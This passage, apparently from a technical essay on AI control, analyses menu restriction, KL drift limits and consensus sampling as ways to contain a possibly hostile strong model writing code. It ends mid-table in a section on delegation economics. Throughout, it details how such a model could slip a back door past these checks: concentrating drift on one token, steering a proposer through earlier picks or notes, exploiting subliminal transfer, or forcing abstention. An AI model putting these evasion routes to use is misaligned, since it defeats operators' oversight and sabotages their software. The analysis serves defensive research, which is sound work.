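Li and colleagues also measured how much the restriction lowers accuracy. Their method, which trained a separate model to pick each token, scored 50.4% on average across five sets of maths problems when the list included tokens from the large model. It scored 47.9% when every token had to come from the small model. They also found a problem with picking tokens that doesn't arise with whole patches. The small model must continue from whatever token the selector picks, and it may not be able to follow a shortcut that the large model would take. Using the large model's ranking to pick from the full list scored 47.2%, about three points below ranking tokens by how well the small model could continue from them.

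A strong model can have a large effect even when it makes few choices. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, let a reasoning model with eight billion parameters write about 4% of a much smaller model's tokens, at the positions where the two disagreed most. The small model's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. When the larger model wrote 25% of the tokens at random positions, accuracy rose only to 26.4%. Words that plan or check the work made up 1.9% of the small model's text but a third of the tokens the larger model wrote.

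In the billing program, one such token might begin a comment describing the next change. If the selector picks "Check", the proposer may then write code that looks up the payment's identifier, but if it picks "Hide", the proposer may write code that suppresses the error message. The proposer writes the rest, so an auditor who counts the selector's tokens will find only one.

### Steps that software can check or undo

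Steps, unlike single tokens, are large enough to test. Researchers who use steps to speed up reasoning usually divide them according to the text's layout. *ConfSpec* (2026), for example, ends each step at the next blank line. For a control measure, it would make more sense to end a step where software can run the program and check whether the last change worked.

Such checks can make the selector much less likely to complete an attack. In the five-step back door, the proposer writes each harmful step one time in four. If tests remove 90% of the harmful versions before the selector sees them, the chance that a menu of 16 still contains one is 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or about 33%. The selector needs one at all five steps, so its chance of completing the back door falls from 95% to 0.4%. A single test of the finished patch that caught 90% of back doors would reduce it only to about 9.5%.

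This assumes that each harmful step looks wrong by itself and that the tests miss harmful steps at random. The two patches that together let customers reuse a payment identifier would pass the tests, because each works correctly on its own.

Software can also undo a step that turns out badly. It could apply each change to a copy of the billing program with invented payments, and restore the previous version if a later test fails. This works only for changes that have had no outside effect, since restoring the code doesn't bring back a refund the program has already paid. The tests should trigger the reversal, because if the selector could do so, it could reject menus and get more versions of every step to choose from.

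Experiments offer only indirect support for menus of steps. In *SSR* (2025), a small model writes whole reasoning steps, and a large one checks them and rewrites some, on the grounds that a complete step often determines whether an answer is correct. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (2025), a small model drafts several versions of a step, and the system rejects and corrects the poor ones. In SpecReason, a similar method, the large model scores each step from 1 to 10. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) warns that such scores can be biased and unreliable.

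Ye and colleagues compared SpecReason with their own token menus, using the same small and large models. SpecReason scored lower on programming (68.0% against 72.6%) and maths (52.3% against 55.8%) but higher on general knowledge (62.4% against 55.6%), so steps can compete with tokens on accuracy. But these step-based systems let the large model write replacements for rejected steps, so they don't show how well it would do if it could only choose. In *Tree of Thoughts*, which came closer to a real menu of steps, a stronger judge added only 12 points, while a stronger proposer added 45.

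Operators could also use two menus in turn, with short items in the first and longer ones in the second. The proposer would first write 16 one-sentence plans, such as "wait longer before trying again" or "give each payment an identifier". After the selector picked a plan, the proposer would write 16 complete patches that follow it, and the selector would pick one of those. The two choices give the selector eight bits and an amplification factor of at most 256. An engineer could read the chosen plan in a few seconds, before the proposer writes any code.

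## Can a limit on drift replace the menu?

A menu stops the strong model from writing its own patches. Operators could instead let it write but limit how far its output can drift from what the trusted model would have written. Such a limit restricts how much the strong model can change the probabilities of different patches, without forbidding any particular patch. The usual measure is KL divergence, the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, given here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

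### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed method, which is designed to stop language models from copying books. The method pairs a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a more capable "risky" model whose training data may include copyrighted work. The safe model is very unlikely to reproduce a novel that wasn't in its training data, but it writes badly. Both models compute probabilities for the next token, and software combines the two sets of probabilities.

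Each token has a budget. The software looks for the probabilities closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within that budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean. If p(x) is the safe model's probability for a token x, and q(x) the risky model's, the software uses

p(x)ʷ × q(x)¹⁻ʷ,

rescaled to add up to one. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software makes it only as large as the budget requires. With no budget, w is 1 and the safe model writes alone. If the risky model's own probabilities fit within the budget, w is 0.

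Suppose again that the next token in a patch can only be "wait" or "stop". The safe model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the risky model 0.3 and 0.7. Equal weights give about 0.57 and 0.43, a drift of 0.14 nats from the safe model. Following the risky model exactly would mean a drift of 0.58 nats.

Unused budget carries forward. If the allowance is 0.3 nats per token and the two models agree perfectly on the first token, the second has 0.6 nats available. In this example, adopting the risky model's probabilities in full on the second token uses 0.58 nats, which leaves 0.02 for later. Carrying budget forward helps because two models agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few.

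Limiting the KL divergence at each token also limits it over the whole text. The divergence over the whole text equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a limit of k nats per token keeps the total for a text of up to T tokens within kT nats.

He and colleagues also found that copying tends to start early in a continuation. Their software therefore checks the prompt for tokens to which the risky model assigns a much higher probability than the safe model does, and subtracts the average of the five largest log ratios from the starting budget. If the prompt is the opening line of a famous novel, the safe model may have to write the first few tokens alone.

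### What the method achieved

He and colleagues trained a safe model called TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, and paired it with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The models continued passages from 16 copyrighted novels and wrote short biographies, which the researchers used to check factual accuracy. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Setting | Budget for 200 tokens | Longest run of words shared with the book, on average | Fluency | Biographical claims supported by a web search |
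|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0 | 1.7 | 3.02 | 9% |
| 0.5 nats per token | 100 nats | 1.7 | 3.52 | 24% |
| 1.5 nats per token | 300 nats | 1.7 | 3.86 | 48% |
| 5 nats per token | 1,000 nats | 3.5 | 4.02 | 53% |
| 15 nats per token | 3,000 nats | 9.9 | 4.02 | 54% |
| Llama alone | No limit | 10.7 | 4.04 | 52% |

They report that, across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping fluency and accuracy close to the risky model's. For this pair, the tighter settings closed nearly all of the gap but lost some quality. Running both models took only about 1.1 times as long as running Llama alone.

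The method also preserved far more of the strong model's ability than a short menu could. On HumanEval programming problems, TinyComma alone solved 1.8% and Llama alone solved 50.6%. Combined, with a limit of 1.5 nats per token, they solved 48.8%. A menu of eight programs written by TinyComma would contain a working program at most 8 × 1.8%, or about 14%, of the time.

But He and colleagues were trying to prevent copying, and Llama wasn't trying to get round the limit. Reproducing a passage that Llama has memorised requires a lot of drift, because TinyComma gives a low probability to one token after another. A hostile model could save its drift for a single token. With 1.5 nats per token, it could match the trusted model exactly for nine tokens and then use 15 nats on the tenth. That is enough to force any token to which the trusted model gives a probability of at least e⁻¹⁵, or about three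 in ten million. In a patch, one such token could reverse a comparison in a security check.

The total budget also allows far more freedom than a menu does. Three hundred nats is 433 bits, equivalent to about 144 successive choices from menus of eight. He and colleagues suggest that their method could apply wherever a trusted model needs to restrain a more capable one, including in code safety. For that purpose, operators would need a much smaller budget and probably a different kind of limit.

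### Average limits and worst-case limits

KL divergence is an average, so a model can stay within a small KL budget while making a rare disaster common. Suppose the trusted model writes a particular back door once in a million patches, and a hostile model raises that probability to r. The cheapest way to do this is to scale down all other patches equally, which gives a KL divergence of

r ln(r/0.000001) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.999999).

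For r = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000 = 0.095 × 11.46 = 1.089, and the second is 0.905 × ln 0.905 = −0.090. They add up to 0.999 nats, so a budget of 1 nat allows the back door in 9.5% of patches. The back door has become 95,000 times as likely, but its large log ratio has a weight of only 9.5% in the average.

A worst-case limit applies to every possible output separately. With a limit of 1 nat, the strong model can't be more than e¹ (about 2.72) times as likely as the trusted model to write any given patch. If the trusted model would write the back door once in a million times, the strong model would write it at most 2.72 times in a million.

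| Limit on the whole patch | Highest chance of the back door with an average limit | Highest chance with a worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2.08 nats | 18.5% | 8 in a million |
| 5 nats | 41% | 148 in a million |
| 13.8 nats or more | No limit | No limit |

A menu of eight independent samples limits drift to ln 8, or 2.08 nats, in the worst case. Software can also enforce a menu without knowing either model's probabilities, whereas enforcing a drift limit requires both models' probabilities at every token.

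*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which introduced Vyas, Kakade and Barak's copyright rule, allows either kind of limit. They mainly use the average because courts judge copying by the similarity of whole works, and a single likely token seldom matters. That reasoning doesn't apply to sabotage.

They also tested a worst-case version, which caps each token's probability at a fixed multiple of the safe model's. With a multiple of two in the earlier example, "stop" can rise from 20% to 40% but not to the 70% the risky model gives it, and "wait" gets the other 60%. This version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the average version, but a worse one for factual accuracy.

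A worst-case limit on each token still becomes weak over a long text, because the factors multiply. At 1.5 nats per token, a 200-token text could be e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, times as likely as under the trusted model. To hold the whole patch to a factor of eight, as a menu of eight does, the 200 tokens would have to share 2.08 nats. Split evenly, that would make each token at most about 1% more likely. If unused nats carried forward, the strong model could use all 2.08 on one decision, raising the probability of its preferred token from 10% to 80%, but the trusted model would have to write everything else.

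A drift limit with a worst-case budget that small could replace a menu without increasing the risk. An ideal version would be slightly better than a menu, for the same reason that a quantilizer is. But that version would have to adjust the probabilities of whole patches, and He and colleagues work token by token because the calculation for whole texts is intractable.

The choice of trusted model matters too. Developers already use KL limits in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to an earlier version that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the reference model predicts what someone trustworthy would do. A cautious predictor can't be certain what that person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an agent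 can exploit those actions while staying within the limit. The researchers trained a language model this way and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, although current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gets a worst-case limit by comparing the probabilities several models assign to the same complete answer. It addresses harms that nobody can find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The model that hid the message assigns that exact picture a much higher probability than other models do, and this difference can be measured even when the picture looks harmless.

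Operators choose s, the number of models they hope are safe, and R, the number of rounds. They don't have to say which models those are. The method then works as follows.

1. Software picks one of the models at random, and that model writes an answer.
2. Every model computes the probability that it would have written exactly that answer.
3. The software averages the s smallest of these probabilities, divides by the average of all of them, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability.
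4. If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains.

With two models and s = 1, the software divides the smaller probability by the average of the two. Suppose a trusted model and a hostile strong model can write three patches for the billing program.

| Patch | Trusted model | Strong model | Chance of acceptance if written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait longer before trying again | 60% | 10% | 0.10/0.35 = 29% |
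| Give each payment an identifier | 40% | 40% | 0.40/0.40 = 100% |
| Back door | 1 in a million | 50% | 4 in a million |

The software draws the back door in about a quarter of rounds but almost never accepts it. The chance of drawing and accepting a patch in one round is the smaller of its two probabilities, so the back door gets through in one round in a million. These smaller probabilities add up to 50% across the three patches, so half of rounds produce a patch. With R = 3, the software abstains 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time, and the chance that the back door gets through is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 in a million.

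In general, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, because there are at most R rounds and the chance of returning an unsafe answer in each round can't exceed that average. In the example, the limit is three in a million. The guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody has written the definition down.

### How consensus sampling compares with a menu

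Kalai and colleagues also prove that another procedure would produce exactly the same results. In that procedure, the safe models write R answers, and the unsafe models influence the outcome only through a number from 1 to R + 1. Each of the first R numbers selects an answer, and the last means abstain. The unsafe models can therefore pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is two bits when R = 3.

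This second procedure is menu restriction with a "none of these" option. With one trusted and one strong model, consensus sampling can't let through more of the strong model's ability than a menu of R patches with an ideal selector. Suppose the strong model in the example is honest and writes the identifier patch 95% of the time and the waiting patch the other 5%. Three rounds of consensus sampling return the identifier patch 74% of the time. A menu of three patches by the trusted model contains it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and an honest selector would pick it whenever it was there.

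Consensus sampling is more useful when operators aren't sure which model to trust. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) explains that with two models the risk is at most a multiple of the safer model's risk. If someone had poisoned the trusted model so that it often wrote a back door, consensus sampling would still keep the back door out as long as the strong model was harmless. A menu has no such guarantee because it relies on the trusted model being safe. Kalai adds that the limit is worth having only for harms that a safe model would almost never cause. If a model gives dangerous answers 5% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate offers little protection.

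The strong model can also stop the system from working. If it puts all its probability on patches that the trusted model rarely writes, the software rejects nearly everything and abstains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can force abstention whenever s is 1. With three models, two of them safe, a single hostile model can't force abstention if the safe ones agree often enough. If the two safe models' probabilities overlap by at least 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 12% after 20 rounds. For this protection, operators would need two trusted models instead of one.

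As with menus, the guarantee weakens with repeated use, because it covers only one prompt at a time and the bits from successive answers add up.

### When honest models don't overlap

Two harmless models may still give very different probabilities to the same long answer, because small differences in wording or style multiply. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. In the earlier example of a patch with 20 design decisions, the strong model makes the better choice on each decision 90% of the time and the trusted model 50% of the time. The overlap between the two models is only about 3%, so the software rejects 97% of rounds. It would need about 70 rounds to return a patch 90% of the time, and the limit on risk would then be 70 times the trusted model's risk. A selector would need far more patches, 1,570, because it would have to imitate the strong model closely, while the software's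 result is a compromise between the two models.

The main experiment avoided this difficulty. Kalai and colleagues used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number one time in three, but consensus sampling never returned one.

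The software abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. These figures are close to the expected rates. The hostile source gave zero probability to every picture except its own, so the software accepted an ordinary picture three-quarters of the time. Ordinary pictures came up in two-thirds of rounds, so each round had a one-half chance of producing an answer. The experiment is a useful check that the method works on real image models, but 30 prompts can't rule out an unsafe rate of several percent, and two independently trained models would agree much less.

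Overlap is larger when answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest building the system around a small model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful. Large models could give it short hints or act as gatekeepers that decide whether its output is valid. The gatekeeper design closely resembles a menu, but hints would let the large models influence what the small model writes.

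### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a follow-up from December 2025, modifies the method to make it more practical. In its tests, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% to 83% of the time. The new version never abstains. If it rejects every answer, it returns one of those that came closest to acceptance, chosen using the probabilities the models gave them.

The fallback adds a term to the limit on risk, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible when R is large. But if the models overlap by only one part in a million, ten rounds all fail more than 99.99% of the time, so nearly every answer is a fallback. A hostile strong model can cause this by keeping its overlap with the trusted model that small.

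The paper reports a large gain in safety, but it measures safety by the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so abstaining counts against the original method. In the main setting, the original method returned a safe model's answer in 20% of runs and abstained in 72%, so it returned an unsafe model's answer in about 8%. The new version returned a safe model's answer in 83% of runs and an unsafe model's answer in the other 17%. It gave far more usable answers, but it also returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often.

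## Can the strong model shape the menu?

The limits on harm from the selector's choices are relative to what the proposer would have done alone, so they offer little protection if the selector can change what the proposer writes. The selector has four main ways to do that. Its earlier picks become part of the program the proposer reads, it may be able to ask for new menus, it may leave notes or files where the proposer will find them, and operators may train the proposer on the selector's choices.

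Of the ways the selector can shape the menu, its earlier picks weaken the limits on harm the least. The limit for harm built up over several menus still holds, because a proposer working alone would also read its earlier patches before writing the next one. The limit for a single harmful patch holds if p covers the worst situation the picks can create. Notes from the selector undermine both limits, because a proposer working alone would never have read them. Training the proposer on the selector's choices also undermines both.

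### Earlier picks

Mistakes in the text a model reads make it more likely to err. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 11 models and eight sets of problems. The models solved the problems from scratch, then tried again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On 211 code-reasoning problems, one wrong solution cut the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 61% to 42%. The strongest models lost much less, but operators are unlikely to use those as proposers.

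Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't solve the problem. On the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues represented each answer as a tree of calculations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. By this count, new answers were closer to the wrong solution than answers written without it. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers, but voting among separate answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

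Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a much simpler task. At each turn, a model looked up the number assigned to a word and added it to a running total. The researchers altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering largely escaped the effect, although Cheng and colleagues found it in such models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a wrong solution, unlike a wrong total, contains an approach the model can copy.

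A good record on a task doesn't guarantee protection from mistakes earlier in the conversation either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same problems with and without such mistakes. It found that success on a problem without the mistakes was a poor predictor of success with them for GPT-4.1, but a fairly good one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These are all side effects that a harmless selector would also cause. Sun and colleagues found that models tend to copy insecure patterns from surrounding code, so one insecure patch in the billing program can make the next menu worse. A hostile selector could exploit this by picking a patch for its effect on later menus, and an auditor who judged that patch by itself might find little wrong with it.

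### Asking for new menus

If the selector may request up to ten more menus of eight patches before it picks, it can choose from up to 88 patches. The upper bound on its chance of picking a harmful one then rises from 8p to 88p.

Requests for extra menus matter more when harm requires several patches. In the earlier example of two patches that were dangerous only together, a hostile selector with one menu for each patch got both about 0.0064% of the time. With ten extra menus for each, it would get both about 0.7% of the time, more than 100 times as often.

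These figures assume that the proposer writes every menu without knowing about the rejected ones. Operators may want to show it the rejected patches so that it tries something different, but then the selector controls what the proposer reads by choosing which menus to reject. If that made a harmful patch ten times as likely on each of the ten later menus, the limit would be 8p + 80 × 10p, or 808p.

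### Notes and files

A selector that returns only numbers can't write notes, but the company may also use the same strong model to write documentation, summarise bug reports or comment on code. The proposer may read all of that.

Models often change their answer after reading another model's. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on labelling texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's label and explanation and then answered again. The influence score ran from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model always switched). Most pairs of the larger models scored above 0.5. Gemma 27B had given the same label on all ten tries for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet its average score on that task was 0.89. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.28.

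Model size didn't reliably predict which model persuaded which. The score depended more on the model being persuaded than on the one trying to persuade it. Operators would therefore have to test their own proposer, preferably on patches, since these experiments covered only choices between two options.

Reasoning helps a model hold its position. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a unanimous group of other models 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. Each model still conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, where a company would most want a strong model's help.

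The models in these two studies only exchanged answers, so the results show how easily models are swayed but not whether any model intended to sway another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a deliberate attempt. Agents instructed to persuade a fellow research agent made it change direction about 21 percentage points more often. Because the researchers supplied the goal, this is evidence only of the agents' ability to persuade.

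### Rewards that favour shaping the menu

A selector could also come to shape later menus without planning to, if operators' methods for improving it happen to reward this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change their own future inputs. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's points, so it should never have cooperated, and with the standard training method it almost never did.

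They then added an outer loop, which ran many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The reward for each round was unchanged. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round had more points, so the loop copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Q-learning, a different learning method, sometimes led to cooperation without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent settled into cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

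Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose articles changed readers' interests and affected who kept using it. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but the readers also changed faster. The researchers had designed the simulation to allow such changes, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased them.

This is a problem for the rule that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward should end with each answer. Operators might follow the rule but still choose each month to keep the version of the selector that had led to the fewest bug reports. They could end up keeping a version that favoured patches like patch 5, which hides the error message. That version would also leave the proposer with fewer reports of real faults to work from.

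### Training on the selector's choices

If the selector picks from 10,000 menus a day, operators could use those 10,000 judgements to train a better proposer. Each pick from a menu of eight carries up to three bits, so a month of picks carries up to 900,000 bits. That could be enough to teach the proposer more than which patches are good.

The worry comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output containing anything but numbers. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists may then name cats when asked for its favourite animal, even though the lists never mention them.

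The effect is much stronger between copies of the same model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on that Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the one built on Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

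Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also mostly disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new training tasks it tested, but it also used LoRA, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

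In these experiments, the teacher writes the training text, which a selector can't do. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a menu. A neutral student wrote five number lists in reply to each prompt, and a judge with a favourite animal picked the best and worst. The researchers trained one copy of the student to prefer the judge's best lists and another to prefer its worst. They counted how often the first copy gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second. If the judge's preference had no effect, the figure should be about 50%.

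| Judge's favourite animal | Software compares the judge's internal probabilities | Judge names its choice | Judge trained to like the animal names its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 82% | 0% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 12% | 84% |
| Panda | 52% | 34% | 62% |

The second and third columns of results come from preliminary tests with two lists per prompt. These tests are the better guide to menu restriction, where the selector names an option and nobody reads its internal probabilities. The trait passed to the student much less reliably in these tests. But figures near zero mean the student's preferences moved strongly in the wrong direction, so training on the picks may change a proposer even when it doesn't copy the selector's preferences.

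Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge model can pass on a trait to a student model through scores alone. The students were small models that wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers and learned only from the judge's scores. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preference moved towards the judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small and rarely changed the student's answers. A fairly typical shift changed the relative probability of two animals by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another family of models or was much larger than the student.

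They then tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had moved towards the judge's preference in four of twelve set-ups and away from it in two. The null results with unrelated judges are encouraging for menus, since the proposer and selector are different models. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that effects of this kind do carry over to different models. It used a small model to select 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000 existing ones to transmit flattery or malice.

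In every case, the researchers gave the teacher or judge its trait but did not tell it to influence the student. The transfer is therefore a side effect of its preference. An honest selector with an odd preference could pass it on just as a hostile one could.

### Shared blind spots

The proposer and selector can also fail together when neither has influenced the other. If both treat a certain insecure function as safe, the proposer will use it and the selector will have no reason to avoid it.

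Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. Suppose each model gets 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 95% of the time, their similarity is

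(0.95 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.73,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option as well.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and each judge favoured models that made similar mistakes to its own, after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The study covers multiple-choice questions and shows only a correlation. It also measured how similarity rises with capability by comparing models of similar ability, so a weak proposer and a strong selector may share fewer mistakes than two strong models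 do.

Other studies find very high agreement on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more agreement among accurate models and among models with shared features, but one pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

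If 30% of the proposer's patches have a flaw that the selector can't recognise, and the flaw doesn't affect its choice in some other way, about 30% of its picks will have that flaw. This is true whether the selector is honest or hostile, because even a hostile one can't seek out a flaw it doesn't recognise. But the flaw may well affect the choice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts another's wrong answer more readily when it tends to make the same mistake itself. An honest selector may therefore pick these flawed patches more often than a random draw would.

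Using a proposer from a different model family than the selector should reduce both shared mistakes and subliminal transfer, but it leaves fewer proposers to choose from. The company that built the strong model may have its best evidence of good behaviour for one of its own older models, and would have to use an outside model it knows less well instead.

### Isolating the proposer

Freezing the proposer once engineers have tested it prevents the selector from having any influence on it through training. But the frozen model falls further behind the company's code and tools over time, and it misses improvements from further training, such as those that reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-14B-Base. Operators can retrain it more safely if tests and engineers supply the judgements. They should then draw the training patches from whole menus, because using only the applied patches would let the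 selector's choices influence the training again. The new version would need the same tests as the old one.

Cutting every channel from the strong model to the proposer is hard. Operators can easily keep the selector's reasoning out of the proposer's prompt. But if the strong model has written half of the billing program, a proposer that isn't allowed to read that code can't repair much. Even where the separation is possible, it deprives the proposer of useful help. Cheng and colleagues found that correct solutions in the prompt generally improved accuracy. Training a proposer to resist bad advice has a similar drawback. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) concludes that methods of making models resist wrong peers also make them learn less from right ones.

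The proposer could instead write all its menus before the selector makes any choice. For ten unrelated bugs, this adds almost no work, and no pick can affect a later menu. It doesn't prevent the selector from combining patches from different menus. It works badly when one repair builds on another, because the proposer would need a separate menu for every pick the selector might make. Three rounds of eight options would take 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 patches, and ten rounds would take more than 1.2 billion. As a compromise, the proposer could write each day's menus overnight, after the program has been checked. The selector's picks would then affect the menus only once a day, but a bug that depends on that morning's repair would have to wait until the next day.

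Capping requests is probably the defence that sacrifices the least performance. A second batch of patches hardly helped GPT-5.4 nano, so a company using it would lose almost nothing by allowing no requests. It would lose more with a proposer whose attempts varied more. Allowing one request sets the limit at 16p instead of 88p.

A proposer given a fresh context for each menu sees the bug report and the current program but no record of earlier menus or picks. This can improve accuracy when the record is full of mistakes, but a proposer with no memory of a failure may repeat it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), agents that tried again when their failed step was no longer in the record repeated it more often than under the alternatives and completed no more tasks. Even with a fresh context, the proposer will read the selector's earlier patches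 because they remain in the program.

A proposer that can't see its own earlier answer could be easier to sway if some of the strong model's writing still reaches it. When Laustsen and colleagues hid Qwen 72B's earlier answer from it, Llama 70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Llama 70B barely changed when its own answer was hidden. Removing only the explanations, leaving bare labels, raised the influence on Qwen to 0.53, so shorter messages aren't necessarily safer.

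Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between copies of their surroundings so that none benefited from the changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. Operators could rotate different selectors between programs, though each selector would then have to learn an unfamiliar program. Rotation does not protect against a hostile selector if the others share its aims, since any of them could finish what it had started.

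Even with these defences, operators would not know whether the selector was influencing the menus. To find out, they could keep a second copy of the billing program in which software picks at random among the patches that pass its tests. The same proposer would write menus for both copies, and engineers would compare the flaw rates. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 labelled patches from each copy, or more if patches on the same menu share their flaws. The comparison could catch a general decline in quality within a day's output, but it would almost certainly miss a rise in back doors from one in a million patches to one in 100,000.

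## How long should the menu be when the selector's aims are in doubt?

Operators who can't tell whether a selector is hostile still have to decide how many options to give it. Economists have studied a similar decision since the 1970s. In their models, a *principal*, such as a company's owner, lets a better-informed *agent*, such as a manager, choose but limits the options. The agent's aims differ from the principal's, and the principal can't use pay to align them. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, give the example of regulators who can only accept or reject what a company proposes.

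The economist Bengt Holmström set out the problem in his doctoral thesis and in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). He showed that, under certain conditions, a principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. Economists now call this the ally principle.

### A cap on a biased manager

Suppose a manager knows the right amount to spend on a project, and the owner knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1 million. The manager likes large projects and always wants to spend $100,000 more than that amount. In units of $1 million, the right amount is θ and the manager wants θ + b, where the bias b is 0.1. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and θ.

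The best rule is a cap of 1 − b, or $900,000. A cap of c binds when the manager wants to spend more than c, which happens when θ is above c − b. The manager then spends exactly c, so c should equal the average right amount in those cases, which is halfway between c − b and 1. Solving c = (c − b + 1)/2 gives c = 1 − b.

With this cap, the manager overspends by 0.1 whenever θ is below 0.8, which contributes 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 to the average loss. When θ is above 0.8, the manager spends 0.9, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and this adds about 0.0007. In general, the average loss is b² − 4b³/3. The table compares it with the loss when the manager has no limit and when the owner ignores the manager and always spends $500,000.

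| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
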